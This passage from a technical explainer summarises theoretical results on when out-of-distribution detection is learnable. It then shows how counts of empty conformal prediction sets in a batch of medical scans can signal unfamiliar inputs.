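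Detection is not learnable if OOD inputs can have any distribution, because they may overlap with familiar inputs, and the best way to treat the overlap depends on how common OOD inputs are. In the extreme case, OOD inputs look exactly like familiar ones. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best rule accepts everything, and if 90% are, the best rule rejects everything. Each rule is wrong 10% of the time in its own case. But the training data are the same in both cases, because they contain no OOD inputs, so any rule based on them must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

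Ruling out overlap doesn't always help. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for classifiers that can accept infinitely many different inputs and have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a type of classifier can divide into two groups in every possible way. Beyond that number, some arrangements of familiar and OOD inputs can't be separated by any classifier of that type. The classifier must then balance false alarms against missed outliers, and the best balance again depends on the unknown share of outliers.

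Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected networks, out-of-distribution detection is learnable when in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs don't overlap if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition because each pixel has a limited number of values. But there are so many possible images that the result gives little reason to expect a realistic amount of training data to be enough.

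Their most practical result applies when there are a limited number of possible familiar distributions, as when researchers work with a few known datasets. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds: for each familiar distribution, one classifier must be close to the best possible on both the familiar data and every OOD distribution under consideration. In the two-class example, suppose outliers can appear only below −10 or above 10. A classifier that rejects everything below −8 or above 8 then works for all of them. If outliers can also appear near 2, no classifier can reject them and still accept the right-hand class.

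Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from familiar images in both content and style, but that we shouldn't expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) drops the requirement that one learning rate must hold for all cases, which makes detection learnable in several situations where it otherwise isn't. Even under this weaker definition of learnability, detection can still be impossible when familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap.

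These results explain why the detection rate has no guarantee like the one on false alarms. To get such a guarantee, a user has to assume something about the outliers or obtain examples of them.

### Evidence from a batch

Several empty sets together can be stronger evidence of novel inputs than any one of them. Suppose 12 of 100 new scans get empty sets at α = 5%. If all the scans were familiar and each had an independent 5% chance of an empty set, the probability of 12 or more would be about 0.4%, so the batch probably contains unfamiliar scans.

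The shared calibration set weakens this evidence. The following probabilities account for that, assuming one threshold for all classes and no ties. They are upper limits because they count every set that misses the true label, even if it isn't empty.

| Calibration examples | Probability of 12 or more empty sets |
|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3% |

With only 100 calibration examples, 12 empty sets are much less surprising. The calculation also assumes that the scans are independent. If the batch contains four scans each of 25 patients, one unusual patient can account for four empty sets. Even with unlimited calibration data, a hospital that tests 250 batches a year should expect about one result this extreme by chance.

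The estimated number of unfamiliar scans in the batch depends on the detection rate. If every unfamiliar scan gets an empty set, about seven are needed to explain the excess. If only 60% do, about 13 are needed, and about eight of the 12 empty sets come from unfamiliar scans. A scan with an empty set in this batch would then have about a 64% chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 11% when only one scan in 100 is unfamiliar, because the base rate is higher in this batch.

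The excess does not reveal which scans are unfamiliar or why, since a new disease and a new scanner can produce the same count.

Too few empty sets in a batch can also indicate that the scans have changed. If familiar scans are known to get empty sets 5% of the time, the probability of none in 100 is about 0.6%. This could happen with LAC if the new scans were far from the training data but the network was very confident about them. Checking for too few empty sets as well as too many would reveal such a change, even though every prediction set in the batch contained a label. If the new scans have the same distribution of scores as the familiar ones, the expected number of empty sets stays the same, and counting them can't reveal the change, however large the batch.
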